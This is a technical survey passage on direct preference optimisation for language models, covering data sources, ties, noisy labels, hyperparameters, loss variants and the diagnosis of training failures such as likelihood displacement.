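The responses in a preference pair can be on-policy, meaning sampled from the model being trained or a recent copy of it, or off-policy, meaning written by people or other models. *DCRM* (2025) notes that off-policy datasets do not depend on which model will be trained, so many developers can use the same one. Developers have to generate new on-policy pairs for each model, but these pairs contain the mistakes that model makes.

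Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, asked when this extra work pays off. They built tasks in which they knew the true reward and could control how far the best responses lay from what the reference model usually wrote:

- In the first, shorter responses were always better, so the model had to move towards outputs it rarely produced.
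- In the second, the best length was the dataset's average of 203 tokens, which the model already tended to write.
- The third kept the reward for short responses but truncated 95% of the training responses, so that the data hardly resembled the model's own output.

Fresh samples helped on both tasks that rewarded short responses, most of all when the data were skewed, but made little difference on the average-length task. The team also tested an on-policy version of DPO. The current policy generated several responses, and a reward model ranked them to form the preference pairs. This version learned faster than ordinary DPO and reached better solutions when the target was far from the reference model.

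These results support on-policy pairs when a model's behavior must change a lot, but the tests of on-policy DPO covered only length tasks and an even simpler toy problem. At full scale, the team tested on-policy sampling with other algorithms. They also kept resampling as the policy changed, which makes their method online training, whereas a fixed set of on-policy pairs becomes outdated as the policy changes during the run.

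The *Tulu 3* experiment is closer to ordinary DPO. Using the same prompts, the team compared pairs written entirely by other models (off-policy), pairs with one response from their own SFT model, and a mixture. Including the model's own responses gave a higher average score than the fully off-policy pairs, though the component labelled on-policy made up only 7% of the final mix for the 8-billion-parameter model. Pan and colleagues also found a small share was enough. With good chosen responses, making 10% of the data on-policy raised the score on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark scored by a model judge, from 34.5 to 39.4. With poor chosen responses, the same change added only 1.9 points. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain in either case.

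Newer evidence complicates the case for using a model's own mistakes as rejected responses. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to write code. They kept the same chosen responses, GPT-4o programs that had passed their tests, and varied only the source of the rejected programs, which had each failed at least one test. Rejected programs from smaller models produced better results than the model's own failures in all 18 combinations they tried. For the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 59.7% when none of the rejected programs came from a 1-billion-parameter Llama to 63.3% when all of them did. Rejected solutions from smaller models also worked better for mathematics, at every model size.

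The team's explanation is that a capable model's own failures are often near misses. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list. A program that returns the smallest number is plainly wrong. One that returns the largest number or zero, whichever is greater, fails only when every number is negative, and shares nearly all its logic with the correct program. Making this near miss less likely can therefore make the correct program less likely too. In a further test, the team chose rejected programs to which the reference model assigned low probability, and these worked better than high-probability ones from every source.

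The studies are compatible if the chosen and rejected responses serve different purposes. Tajwar and colleagues took both responses from the policy, so sampling also produced better chosen responses for the model to move towards. Cai and colleagues supplied excellent chosen responses from outside and had already trained their models on GPT-4o's programs, so the rejected response's role was to provide contrast. Step-DPO, covered later, tests self-generated text for single reasoning steps.

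### Delta Learning: weak responses over weaker ones

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, proposed that a model can learn from the difference in quality between the two responses in a pair, even when both are worse than what it already writes.

The first test used a feature that is easy to count, the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 5.9. SFT on responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4, as expected when a model imitates its training examples. DPO with three-heading responses as chosen and two-heading ones as rejected raised it to 81.1, and the model began to turn almost every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with three headings on each side left it almost unchanged at 6.1. The model had learned the direction of the difference between the paired responses and gone far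 beyond the number of headings in either.

A second test used pairs that differed in general quality. DPO trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, so the chosen responses were no better than what it already produced. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Using SFT on the same chosen responses instead lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the pairs reversed lowered it to 63.2.

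In their main experiment, Geng and colleagues tested a replacement for Tülu 3's preference data. They kept Tülu 3's 271,000 prompts and 8-billion-parameter SFT model but removed every strong model from the pipeline. One small model generated all the chosen responses and the next smaller model in its family generated all the rejected ones, so no judge had to compare them. This avoided roughly $10,000 of GPT-4o labelling and cut the computation for generating responses to about 6% of the original.

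| Training pairs | Chosen model's average | Chosen model's GSM8K | Chosen model's MATH | Average after training | GSM8K after | MATH after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | – | – | 57.2 | 76.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 66.2 | 41.6 | 59.3 | 79.8 | 39.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 75.7 | 39.6 | 61.1 | 81.5 | 40.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 77.7 | 63.1 | 63.4 | 83.4 | 42.6 |
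| Tülu 3's original pairs | – | – | – | 63.0 | 84.2 | 42.6 |

Training on the best weak set gave an average score across 11 benchmarks 0.4 points higher than training on Tülu 3's set, a difference best read as a tie. The results were also roughly tied for OLMo 2 7B, which scored 55.0 with the weak data and 54.8 with its original preference data.

The three chosen models were weak on average, but all of them were much better than the SFT model at MATH, so the gains there could come partly from learning from models that are better at math. GSM8K is a cleaner test because Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored almost 10 points below the SFT model on it, and training on its responses still raised the SFT model's score by 3.8 points.

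Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the claim for a simple linear classifier, where a model's accuracy depends on the cosine of the angle between its parameters and the true ones. Suppose the better teacher has a cosine of 0.3, the worse one 0.1, and the student 0.6. Training on either teacher alone would make the student worse. But preference training moves the student along the difference between the teachers, which has a component of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 in the direction of the true parameters. The teachers' errors would undo this improvement if they lined up with the student's errors, but they rarely do in a space with many dimensions. Training has to stop before the student starts to learn the teachers' errors as well.

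Geng and colleagues trained on responses from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap in ratings grew to about 0.55 points, but larger gaps brought little further improvement. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion one left the student worse than before training. In both runs, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses fell together. Geng and colleagues suspect that training was suppressing good behaviour, since even the rejected responses were far better than the student's own. Olmo 3 later applied the weak-over-weaker idea to whole reasoning traces.

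### Does the chosen response matter more than the gap?

Pan and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same SFT model. They had a reward model rank five responses to each prompt, then varied one side of the pair at a time. On UltraFeedback prompts, when they always used the worst response as the rejected one, improving the chosen response from low-ranked to best raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5. When they always used the best response as the chosen one, the score varied only between 33.6 and 36.5 as they changed the rejected response. Widening the gap between chosen and rejected responses while holding the chosen ones fixed added 0.8 to 1.4 points.

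Their theory helps to reconcile the two papers. If the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × [π_chosen(y | x) / π_rejected(y | x)]^(1/β)

Suppose the reference model checks its arithmetic in 50% of responses, and the chosen responses come from a weaker model that does so in 40%. With β = 1:

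- If the rejected responses come from the reference model, the formula gives 40%. The policy copies the chosen model and gets worse.
- If they come from a still weaker model that checks only 20% of the time, the formula gives 73%, higher than any of the three models.

At β = 0.1, the second case gives more than 99.9%, which resembles the runaway headings. Delta Learning is an example of this case. Pan and colleagues emphasise the first case, in which the quality of the chosen responses limits how good the model can become. They confirmed this by regenerating the rejected responses from the current policy throughout training. On UltraFeedback prompts, the resulting model scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, close to the 35.8 from SFT on the chosen responses alone. Their result may also explain why Cai and colleagues gained so little from a model's own failures, since their models had already undergone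 SFT on the same teacher's output.

The two studies' measurements also agree more than their main conclusions do. Geng and colleagues found that the quality of chosen responses matters until it roughly matches that of the model being trained, after which improvements add little. Pan and colleagues' weaker chosen responses may have been below that level, and the gaps between their chosen and rejected responses may already have been wide enough for the benefit to level off. Pan and colleagues also drew their main conclusion from AlpacaEval 2. On GSM8K, the same improvement in chosen responses changed the score by about one point.

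Neither account neatly fits the AlpacaEval 2 results. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B have similar scores, 18.7 and 17.8, and lead the smaller models in their families by similar margins. Yet the Tülu model scored 24.9 after training on the Llama pairs and 36.1 after training on the Qwen pairs. Some property of the responses besides average quality and the size of the gap must be involved.

### Ties

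In the Moon example, A and B are almost equally good. The ideal margin for a true tie is zero, because the log-odds of an even preference are zero, but DPO has no label for a tie. If the dataset always lists responses like A as the winner, the margin keeps growing. Splitting the labels evenly keeps the margin near zero, because moving away from zero raises the average loss. A margin of 2 gives a loss of 0.13 when the label agrees with it and 2.13 when it doesn't, an average of 1.13, compared with 0.69 at a margin of zero.

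Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, measured how tied pairs affect DPO in translation and summarisation. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding tied pairs to the training data for ordinary DPO lowered performance and kept the policy closer to the reference model. This supports the common practice of discarding tied pairs, as the developers of Llama 3 did.

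Discarding ties has a cost, however. Models that had trained only on clear pairs gave tied pairs preference probabilities close to 0 or 1, as if one translation were obviously better. Chen and colleagues therefore replaced Bradley–Terry with two older formulas that include ties. In the Rao–Kupper version, a response wins only if its lead exceeds a threshold α:

P(A wins) = σ(margin − α)

P(B wins) = σ(−margin − α)

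The remaining probability is that of a tie. With α = log 3 ≈ 1.1, the value the team used, two equal responses tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. At a margin of 2, A wins 71% of the time, B wins 4%, and they tie 25%. The loss widens the margin on clear pairs and shrinks it towards zero on tied ones. The second formula, Davidson's, has a similar effect. Both performed as well as DPO trained on clear pairs alone, while staying closer to the reference model. A developer who has already paid for tied judgments could use them this way, though Chen and colleagues tested only models of 7 billion parameters or fewer.

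### Wrong labels

A wrong label does more damage than a tie because DPO gives more weight to pairs that the policy ranks against their label. Once the policy has learned to prefer A to D, a similar pair with its label reversed gets much more weight in the update than a correctly labelled one.

Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed conservative DPO in 2023 to limit this damage. For an assumed error rate ε, it mixes the loss for the given label with the loss for the opposite one:

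(1 − ε) × [−log σ(margin)] + ε × [−log σ(−margin)]

This changes the weight in the gradient from σ(−margin) to σ(−margin) − ε. With ε = 0.1, the weight reaches zero at a margin of 2.2, the limit given earlier. At a margin of −4 the weight is still 0.88, so the correction barely reduces the effect of a label that conflicts with the policy.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, object that the conservative loss is biased: averaged over random label errors, it does not equal the loss on clean data. Their version does. It subtracts the opposite-label loss and rescales the result:

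{(1 − ε) × [−log σ(margin)] − ε × [−log σ(−margin)]} / (1 − 2ε)

The two corrections change the weight in opposite directions. The robust loss adds a constant, 0.125 at ε = 0.1, so correctly labelled pairs produce larger updates, which on average cancel the effect of the wrong labels. Because the weight never reaches zero, margins can again grow without limit, which the conservative loss prevents. In experiments with artificially flipped labels, on film-review sentiment and Anthropic's dialogue data, the robust version outperformed both plain and conservative DPO. Its theoretical error bound grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2ε), which is 1.25 when 10% of labels are wrong and 5 when 40% are.

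Both corrections need an estimate of ε, which Chowdhury and colleagues tune on held-out data, and both assume that every pair is equally likely to be mislabeled. Real mistakes are probably more common in close pairs like A and B, where they do less harm. Geng and colleagues' experiment suggests that plain DPO can tolerate many mislabeled pairs. Their rule labels the larger model's response as better. GPT-4o's labels differed from the rule's on about one pair in five, yet training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from the rule.

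## Setting up a run: reference model, settings and loss variants

### Choosing the reference model

In most runs, the reference model is a frozen copy of the checkpoint from which the policy starts training. Hugging Face's open-source *DPO Trainer* makes this copy automatically unless the user supplies a different model. If the reference differs from the starting policy, the margins no longer start at zero, so the first logged loss will not be 0.69.

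The reference model should already be fairly likely to write responses like those in the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues used the SFT model that had generated the responses in the pairs when they had it. For Anthropic's dialogue data they had no such model, so they first ran SFT on the chosen responses and used the result as both starting point and reference. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, did the same with an only pre-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B. After one pass of SFT over UltraFeedback's chosen responses, the model scored 6.7 on AlpacaEval 2, and DPO raised the score to 23.4.

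This extra stage makes sense only if the chosen responses are better than what the model already writes. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, SFT on weaker responses lowered the average score.

The SFT stage can be short. Gorbatovski and colleagues ran it on fractions of UltraChat, a set of 207,865 conversations, and then trained with eight different preference losses. About 10% of the conversations was enough to reach at least 95% of the score obtained with the full set. When they used less than 5%, DPO and IPO were generally the most robust.

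### Caching the reference log-probabilities

The reference model doesn't change during an ordinary run, so a developer can compute its log-probabilities for the dataset once, save them, and remove the model from memory. Lambert estimates that this cuts peak memory by about half. Each pair needs only two saved numbers, so 260,000 pairs take about 2 megabytes.

Hugging Face's trainer has an option for this, which is off by default. It doesn't work with streamed datasets, or with another option that periodically moves the reference model towards the policy. Dropout is off by default and should stay off, because using it in either model would add random noise to the log ratios.

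Developers who train with low-rank adapters (LoRA) have less need for a cache. Adapters are small sets of extra weights. Training changes only these and leaves the original network frozen, so switching the adapters off recovers the starting model without a second copy.

### The loss in code

With the four log-probabilities in hand, the loss takes four lines of Python:

```python
policy_gap = policy_logp_chosen - policy_logp_rejected
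reference_gap = ref_logp_chosen - ref_logp_rejected
margin = beta * (policy_gap - reference_gap)
loss = -logsigmoid(margin).mean()
```

Each log-probability is a sum over the response's tokens, excluding the prompt tokens. For the earlier example pair, the policy gap is −49 − (−51) = 2 and the reference gap is −50 − (−48) = −2. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.4 and the loss is 0.51, as before.

By default, Hugging Face's trainer cuts each sequence, prompt included, to 1,024 tokens and discards the end, so the log-probability sums leave out any later tokens. For a mathematics solution, this may remove the final answer, which could be the only difference between the chosen and rejected responses.

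### β, learning rate, batch size and epochs

Except for β, published settings vary less than the number of DPO papers might suggest. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the settings from Zephyr, one of the first successful open models to use DPO. In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) retrained the openly documented Olmo 3 7B to test whether anyone can detect which texts a model has trained on. The DPO stage of that retraining used 260,000 preference pairs.

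| Run | Learning rate | Batch size | β | Epochs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DPO paper | 1e-6 | 64 | 0.1 (0.5 for summarisation) | Not given | Summed |
| Hugging Face defaults | 1e-6 | 8 per GPU | 0.1 | 3 | Summed |
| Llama 3 8B with Zephyr's settings | 5e-7 | Not given | 0.01 | 1 | Summed |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Gorbatovski and colleagues | 1e-6 | 128 | 0.003 | 1 | Summed |
| Olmo 3 7B, Zhang and colleagues | 1e-6 | 32 | 5 | 1 | Length-normalised in the Olmo 3 recipe |

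DPO uses low learning rates. Gorbatovski and colleagues used 6e-6 for SFT, but their best DPO runs used between 3e-7 and 1e-6. Adapters use higher rates because training changes far fewer weights, and Hugging Face suggests about 1e-5 for them.

The best β depended heavily on the model and the task. In the same project, it was 0.05 for summarisation with Llama 3.2 3B, 0.01 for general chat with that model, and 0.003 for general chat with Llama 3.1 8B. For mathematics, it was 0.1 with Qwen2.5 7B and 0.05 with the 14B version. The common default of 0.1 was best in only one of the six set-ups.

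β and the learning rate also interact. β multiplies the whole gradient, but Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales updates by the typical size of recent gradients, so this factor largely cancels. What remains is β's effect on the weight σ(−margin). With β = 0.1, the weight on a pair falls to 0.1 once the gap between its log ratios reaches 22. With β = 0.003, the gap would have to reach about 730. The weight then hardly changes during a short run, and the learning rate and the number of updates mostly decide how far the policy moves.

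Batch size matters partly because it sets the number of updates. One epoch over 260,000 pairs gives about 8,100 updates at a batch size of 32 and about 2,000 at 128, so copying a learning rate without the batch size can produce quite a different run.

One epoch is the usual choice and is safer than Hugging Face's default of three, because margins can grow large once a model starts to memorise pairs. For a summed loss, a first sweep could cover learning rates of 3e-7, 5e-7 and 1e-6 with β at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1.

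The Olmo 3 settings appear to have worked. After DPO, the model scored 77.8% on a 500-problem subset of MATH, compared with 60.0% for the team's SFT model, and 26.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 3.3%. These differences don't isolate the effect of DPO, because the DPO run started from the official Olmo 3 SFT checkpoint rather than the team's own SFT model.

### Summed and length-normalised losses

The β of 5 in the table looks like an outlier only because it belongs to a different loss. Length-normalised DPO divides each log ratio by the number of tokens in the response, written |chosen| and |rejected|:

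−log σ((β / |chosen|) × log[π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)] − (β / |rejected|) × log[π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x)])

Suppose the chosen response has 100 tokens and a log ratio of 5, and the rejected one has 200 tokens and a log ratio of −10:

- Summed, with β = 0.1: margin = 0.1 × (5 + 10) = 1.5
- Length-normalised, with β = 5: margin = 5 × (5/100 + 10/200) = 0.5

Swapping the two β values would give margins of 75 and 0.01. A margin of 75 would give the pair almost no weight, while a margin of 0.01 would leave its weight the same as before training.

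The conversion between summed and normalised β depends on response length. If both responses have the same length, a normalised β of 5 matches a summed β of 0.1 for 50-token answers, 0.01 for 500-token answers and 0.001 for 5,000-token reasoning traces. If the lengths differ, the policy can rank a pair correctly under one loss and incorrectly under the other. For example, if a 100-token chosen response has a log ratio of −4 and a 400-token rejected one has a log ratio of −8, the summed margin is positive (−4 is higher than −8) but the normalised margin is negative (−0.04 per token is lower than −0.02).

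Without length normalisation, a long response can build up a large log ratio from tiny changes to each token, so length can outweigh content in the loss. *When Data is the Algorithm* used the normalised loss for eight models, with β = 5 for seven of them and β = 0.5 for the smallest OLMo 2. It also describes DPO as inherently length-normalised, which is wrong for the original loss, because that loss sums the per-token log ratios without dividing by length.

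Papers don't always make clear which version was used. Zhang and colleagues give the summed formula with β = 5. With that formula, a gap of 0.44 between the log ratios would cut a pair's weight to 0.1, so training could barely have changed the model. Before copying a β, it helps to check whether the code divides by response length. In Hugging Face's trainer, the normalised version is the loss type `sigmoid_norm`.

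### Variants and the problems they address

That trainer lists 15 loss types, and other variants have their own trainers. Earlier sections covered IPO, which limits the margin, and conservative DPO, which allows for wrong labels. Five other variants come up often.

**SimPO.** Even with a positive DPO margin, the policy may still be more likely to write the rejected response. Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) removes the reference and compares the policy's average log-probability per token:

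−log σ((β / |chosen|) × log π(chosen | x) − (β / |rejected|) × log π(rejected | x) − γ)

The constant γ is a target for β times the gap in average per-token log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses. If the chosen response averages −1.0 and the rejected one −1.2, then with β = 2 and γ = 1 the expression inside σ is 2 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.6. The loss is 1.04 even though the chosen response already scores higher, and it stays above 0.69 until the gap reaches γ / β = 0.5.

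SimPO needs no reference model, which saves memory and computation, although caching already gives DPO most of the memory saving. But nothing in SimPO's loss keeps the policy close to its starting point, and it has a second setting, γ, to tune. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the best β for SimPO was between 0.5 and 2 on chat and summarisation but 20 on mathematics, while the best γ / β ranged from 0.05 to 0.8.

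**ORPO.** Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) is meant to replace two training stages with one. It adds a preference term to the ordinary SFT loss:

−log π(chosen | x) − λ × log σ(log[odds(chosen) / odds(rejected)]), where odds(y) = π(y | x) / (1 − π(y | x))

Implementations use a per-token average probability here because the probability of a whole response is close to zero. If the average is 0.5 for the chosen response and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.67, and the log of their ratio is 0.41.

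ORPO needs neither a reference model nor a separate SFT run, but training in a single stage hurt its performance in Gorbatovski and colleagues' test on Llama 3.1 8B. In its original form, ORPO scored 14.8 on AlpacaEval 2. Running SFT first and then using only the preference term gave up the convenience that set ORPO apart, but raised the score to 24.1, about level with DPO's 23.4.

**KTO.** Many products collect a thumbs up or thumbs down on single responses, which gives no pairs at all. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) summarises Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) as replacing pairwise preferences with a utility over unpaired examples. The utility comes from prospect theory, in which people judge gains and losses against a reference point. With u for a response's log ratio, the losses are

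Good response: λ_good × [1 − σ(β × (u − z))]

Bad response: λ_bad × [1 − σ(β × (z − u))]

The reference point z is an estimate of the policy's current KL divergence from the reference model. If z = 1, β = 0.1 and λ_good = 1, a good response with u = 3 has a loss of 1 − σ(0.2) = 0.45. The two λ weights can compensate for a dataset with many more good examples than bad ones. KTO still requires a reference model, and estimating z takes extra computation on each batch. A developer who already has pairs can split each into one good and one bad example, but this loses the information that both answered the same prompt.

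**Offset DPO.** DPO treats a slight preference and an overwhelming one alike. Offset DPO, as Lambert describes it, requires the chosen response to win by more when the preference is stronger:

−log σ(margin − Δ)

The offset Δ grows with the difference between the two responses' scores. In the Moon example, response A scored 0.25 points higher than B and 2.75 higher than D. If Δ equals the score difference, a margin of 1 gives a loss of 0.39 for the first pair and 1.91 for the second. The Rao–Kupper formula for ties has the same form but uses one threshold for every pair. Offset DPO takes almost no extra compute, but it needs scores whose sizes are meaningful, and a judge's ratings from 1 to 5 may not be that precise. Its abbreviation, ODPO, can also stand for online DPO.

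**APO.** DPO leaves both implicit rewards free to rise or fall together. Anchored Preference Optimization (APO) specifies the direction, and has two main versions. With r̂ for the implicit reward, they are

APO-Zero: −σ(r̂(chosen)) + σ(r̂(rejected))

APO-Down: σ(r̂(chosen)) − σ(r̂(chosen) − r̂(rejected))

APO-Zero raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. APO-Down lowers both, but lowers the rejected one more. Hugging Face recommends APO-Zero when the model's outputs are worse than the chosen responses and APO-Down when they are better. Neither needs more memory than DPO, but the developer has to know which case applies, and one dataset may contain both. Unlike DPO, APO-Zero gives little weight to pairs that the policy ranks badly wrong, because its gradient is largest when an implicit reward is near zero and shrinks as the reward moves away from zero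 in either direction. This should limit the damage from mislabeled pairs but make difficult pairs harder to learn.

### How much the variant matters

Most papers that introduce a new loss compare it with DPO and usually report that the new loss performs better. The comparison is fair only if both losses were tuned equally. Gorbatovski and colleagues therefore compared eight losses using the same SFT models and data, and tried at least six values of β and several learning rates for most of them. They moved ORPO's SFT term into a separate training stage and added a β to the remaining loss.

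The table shows results from three of their tests. The first is the share of Llama 3.2 3B's summaries that a GPT-4o judge preferred to reference summaries. The second is Llama 3.1 8B's score on ArenaHard, a set of difficult chat prompts where answers are graded by a model. The third is Qwen2.5 14B's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Summaries (%) | ArenaHard (%) | Mathematics (%) |
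|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 35.6 | 2.6 | 24.0 |
| DPO | 91.2 | 19.0 | 32.8 |
| IPO | 91.4 | 19.1 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | 91.6 | 21.5 | 31.5 |
| ORPO, preference term only | 90.2 | 20.9 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | 92.6 | 17.3 | 30.8 |
| Three other losses | 87.2–91.8 | 13.5–15.2 | 30.8–31.0 |

Going from SFT to any of the losses helped far more than switching between losses. SimPO scored 2.5 points higher than DPO on ArenaHard, where each score has a margin of error of about 2 points, and 1.3 points lower in mathematics.

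On ArenaHard, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one. The pairwise losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) depend on the difference between two responses' scores, while the pointwise losses (APO-Zero and the other three) push each response's score up or down separately. There are 70 ways to divide eight losses into two groups of four, so this result would arise by chance one time in 70.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses use part of a model's capacity to shift all the scores for a prompt together, which doesn't change the ranking. In a toy experiment with very small networks, the gap between pointwise and pairwise losses was clearest at an intermediate size. Larger networks had enough capacity to both shift the scores and learn the ranking, while the smallest did poorly under either loss. This would explain why the summarisation results, which come from an easy task,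 show no such gap.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) tested more losses with less tuning. Li trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B with 20 versions of the DPO loss, five times each, on pairs built from GSM8K problems. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Li found none significantly better than plain DPO, but five runs per loss are too few to rule out modest gains. Even ORPO, which averaged 53.9% against DPO's 49.8%, missed the strict significance threshold.

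SimPO was the only loss that differed significantly, scoring 11.5 points below DPO. The settings may explain much of this difference. Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 for SimPO, so the target per-token gap was 5, ten times the usual recommendation. Reaching it would make the chosen response's tokens about 150 times as likely, on average, as the rejected one's. Yet with the same settings at 7 billion parameters, SimPO came first, with 85.8% to DPO's 83.9%. Those runs used adapters with a learning rate of 1e-6, a tenth of what Hugging Face suggests, so that ranking may also be due more to the settings than to the losses.

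Much of the variation on GSM8K probably came from formatting. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% when the answer had to appear in the exact expected format and 62.9% under more flexible scoring. Five training methods differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K at 1.5 billion parameters but by only 0.54 points on MATH. Li estimates that model size changed GSM8K scores by about 50 points and the choice of loss by about 1.

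Lambert similarly thinks the algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data. The data experiments described earlier support this. Pan and colleagues gained more than 10 points on AlpacaEval 2 by improving the chosen responses, several times the spread among the tuned pairwise losses. For a first run with ordinary pairs, it makes sense to use plain or length-normalised DPO and spend the effort on the data, β and the learning rate. KTO is a separate case because it can use data that DPO cannot.

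New variants keep reporting gains all the same. Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, starts from the observation that DPO learns only from the two stored responses and ignores what the reference model would itself have written. The method, DPO with Penalization, generates that response in advance by always taking the reference model's most probable next token. It then adds a penalty that makes this response less likely:

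loss = DPO loss + λ × w × penalty, where w = max(0, log π(rejected | x) − log π(chosen | x))

The weight w is zero once the policy assigns a higher probability to the chosen response than to the rejected one. In the worked example, the log-probabilities start at −50 for the chosen response and −48 for the rejected one, so w is 2. After training they are −49 and −51, so the penalty no longer applies. Because the log-probabilities are summed, the penalty will tend to apply for more of training when the chosen response is longer than the rejected one.

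On AlpacaEval 2, the method's length-adjusted scores were 46.4 with Llama 3 8B and 78.2 with Gemma 2 9B, 2.3 and 3.3 points above the best of three other losses, which included DPO and SimPO. But Sun chose the penalty's settings on the same benchmark and reports no repeated runs. With Llama, the second-best setting scored 45.1 and the fifth-best scored 43.5, which is below SimPO's 44.0, so the size of the gain depends on tuning on the test benchmark. The penalty also applies whether or not the reference model's response is bad, and Sun leaves open how to tell when a response should be suppressed.

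Sun abbreviates the method to DPOP, but that abbreviation was already in use for DPO-Positive, an unrelated 2024 method for keeping the chosen response's probability from falling.

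## Reading a training run and recognising failure

The DPO loss can fall steadily while the model gets worse. It depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses in the dataset, so it doesn't show how likely either response has become or what the model generates when sampled.

### What to log

Seven curves are enough to catch most failures:

| Curve | What it measures | In a healthy run |
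|---|---|---|
| Chosen log-probability | Average over the chosen responses | Roughly flat, or falls slowly |
| Rejected log-probability | Average over the rejected responses | Falls faster than the chosen one |
| Margin | Chosen implicit reward minus rejected | Starts at 0, rises, then slows |
| Pair accuracy | Share of pairs with a positive margin | Climbs above 50% on held-out pairs, but stops well short of 100% if labels are noisy |
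| KL divergence | Average log ratio over the policy's own responses | Rises, then slows |
| Response length | Average tokens per generated response | Stays close to the lengths in the training pairs |
| Held-out scores | Win rates, task accuracy, refusal rate | Improve or hold steady |

The first four take little extra computation once the loss has been calculated. They are worth computing on held-out pairs too, because a margin that grows only on the training pairs is a sign of memorisation. The last three require the policy to generate text, so a developer might compute them only at saved checkpoints.

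Pair accuracy is a poor guide for choosing the best checkpoint. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) compared it with win rates judged by GPT-4 and found little or no relationship for DPO. Training loss was no better a guide. For IPO, accuracy and win rate were weakly related, but only because larger models did better on both. The relationship disappeared among models of the same size.

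### When both probabilities fall

Take the earlier pair, to which the reference model gives log-probabilities of −50 (chosen) and −48 (rejected). Suppose training moves them to −55 and −60. With β = 0.1:

- The chosen response's log ratio is −5, so its implicit reward is −0.5.
- The rejected response's log ratio is −12, so its implicit reward is −1.2.
- The margin is −0.5 − (−1.2) = 0.7, and the loss is −log σ(0.7) ≈ 0.40.

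The loss has fallen below 0.69, and the pair counts as correctly ranked. But the chosen response has become about 150 (e⁵) times less likely. The margin grew because the rejected response became about 160,000 times less likely.

During DPO training, the margin between the chosen and rejected responses can widen even as the log-probability of the chosen response falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is common in practice, and Lambert shows this in a DPO run on a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model.

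A 150-fold fall in the response's probability may not be serious. If the response has 100 tokens, each one has become only about 5% less likely on average. The response also started with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²², so its fall frees almost no probability for other responses. The danger is that the same update changes the probabilities of many other responses, including ones outside the dataset.

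### Similar pairs and the loss of refusals

Researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interference between training examples, or the SFT stage. To test whether displacement can occur without them, Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt with one-token responses. Each prompt gave a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed.

Training OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs. Much of that probability went to "Yes". Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" cut the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" became more likely. Results were similar without an SFT stage and with IPO in place of DPO.

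A simplified example shows how this can happen. A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying its internal state by a vector for that token. Suppose the state and the vectors are single numbers, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. DPO moves the state in the direction of the chosen token minus the rejected one, which is −1 − (−2) = +1. A move of one unit changes the scores as follows:

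- "Never" falls by 2.
- "No" falls by 1.
- "Yes" rises by 1.

"No" has gained on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained on both. The negative answers share most of their meaning, so subtracting one's vector from the other's cancels what they have in common and can leave a direction that points towards "Yes". Real vectors have thousands of dimensions, and training also changes the token vectors, so the outcome varies from pair to pair. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" was mostly benign. The probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the responses that gained were variants such as "yes" and "Yes" with a leading space.

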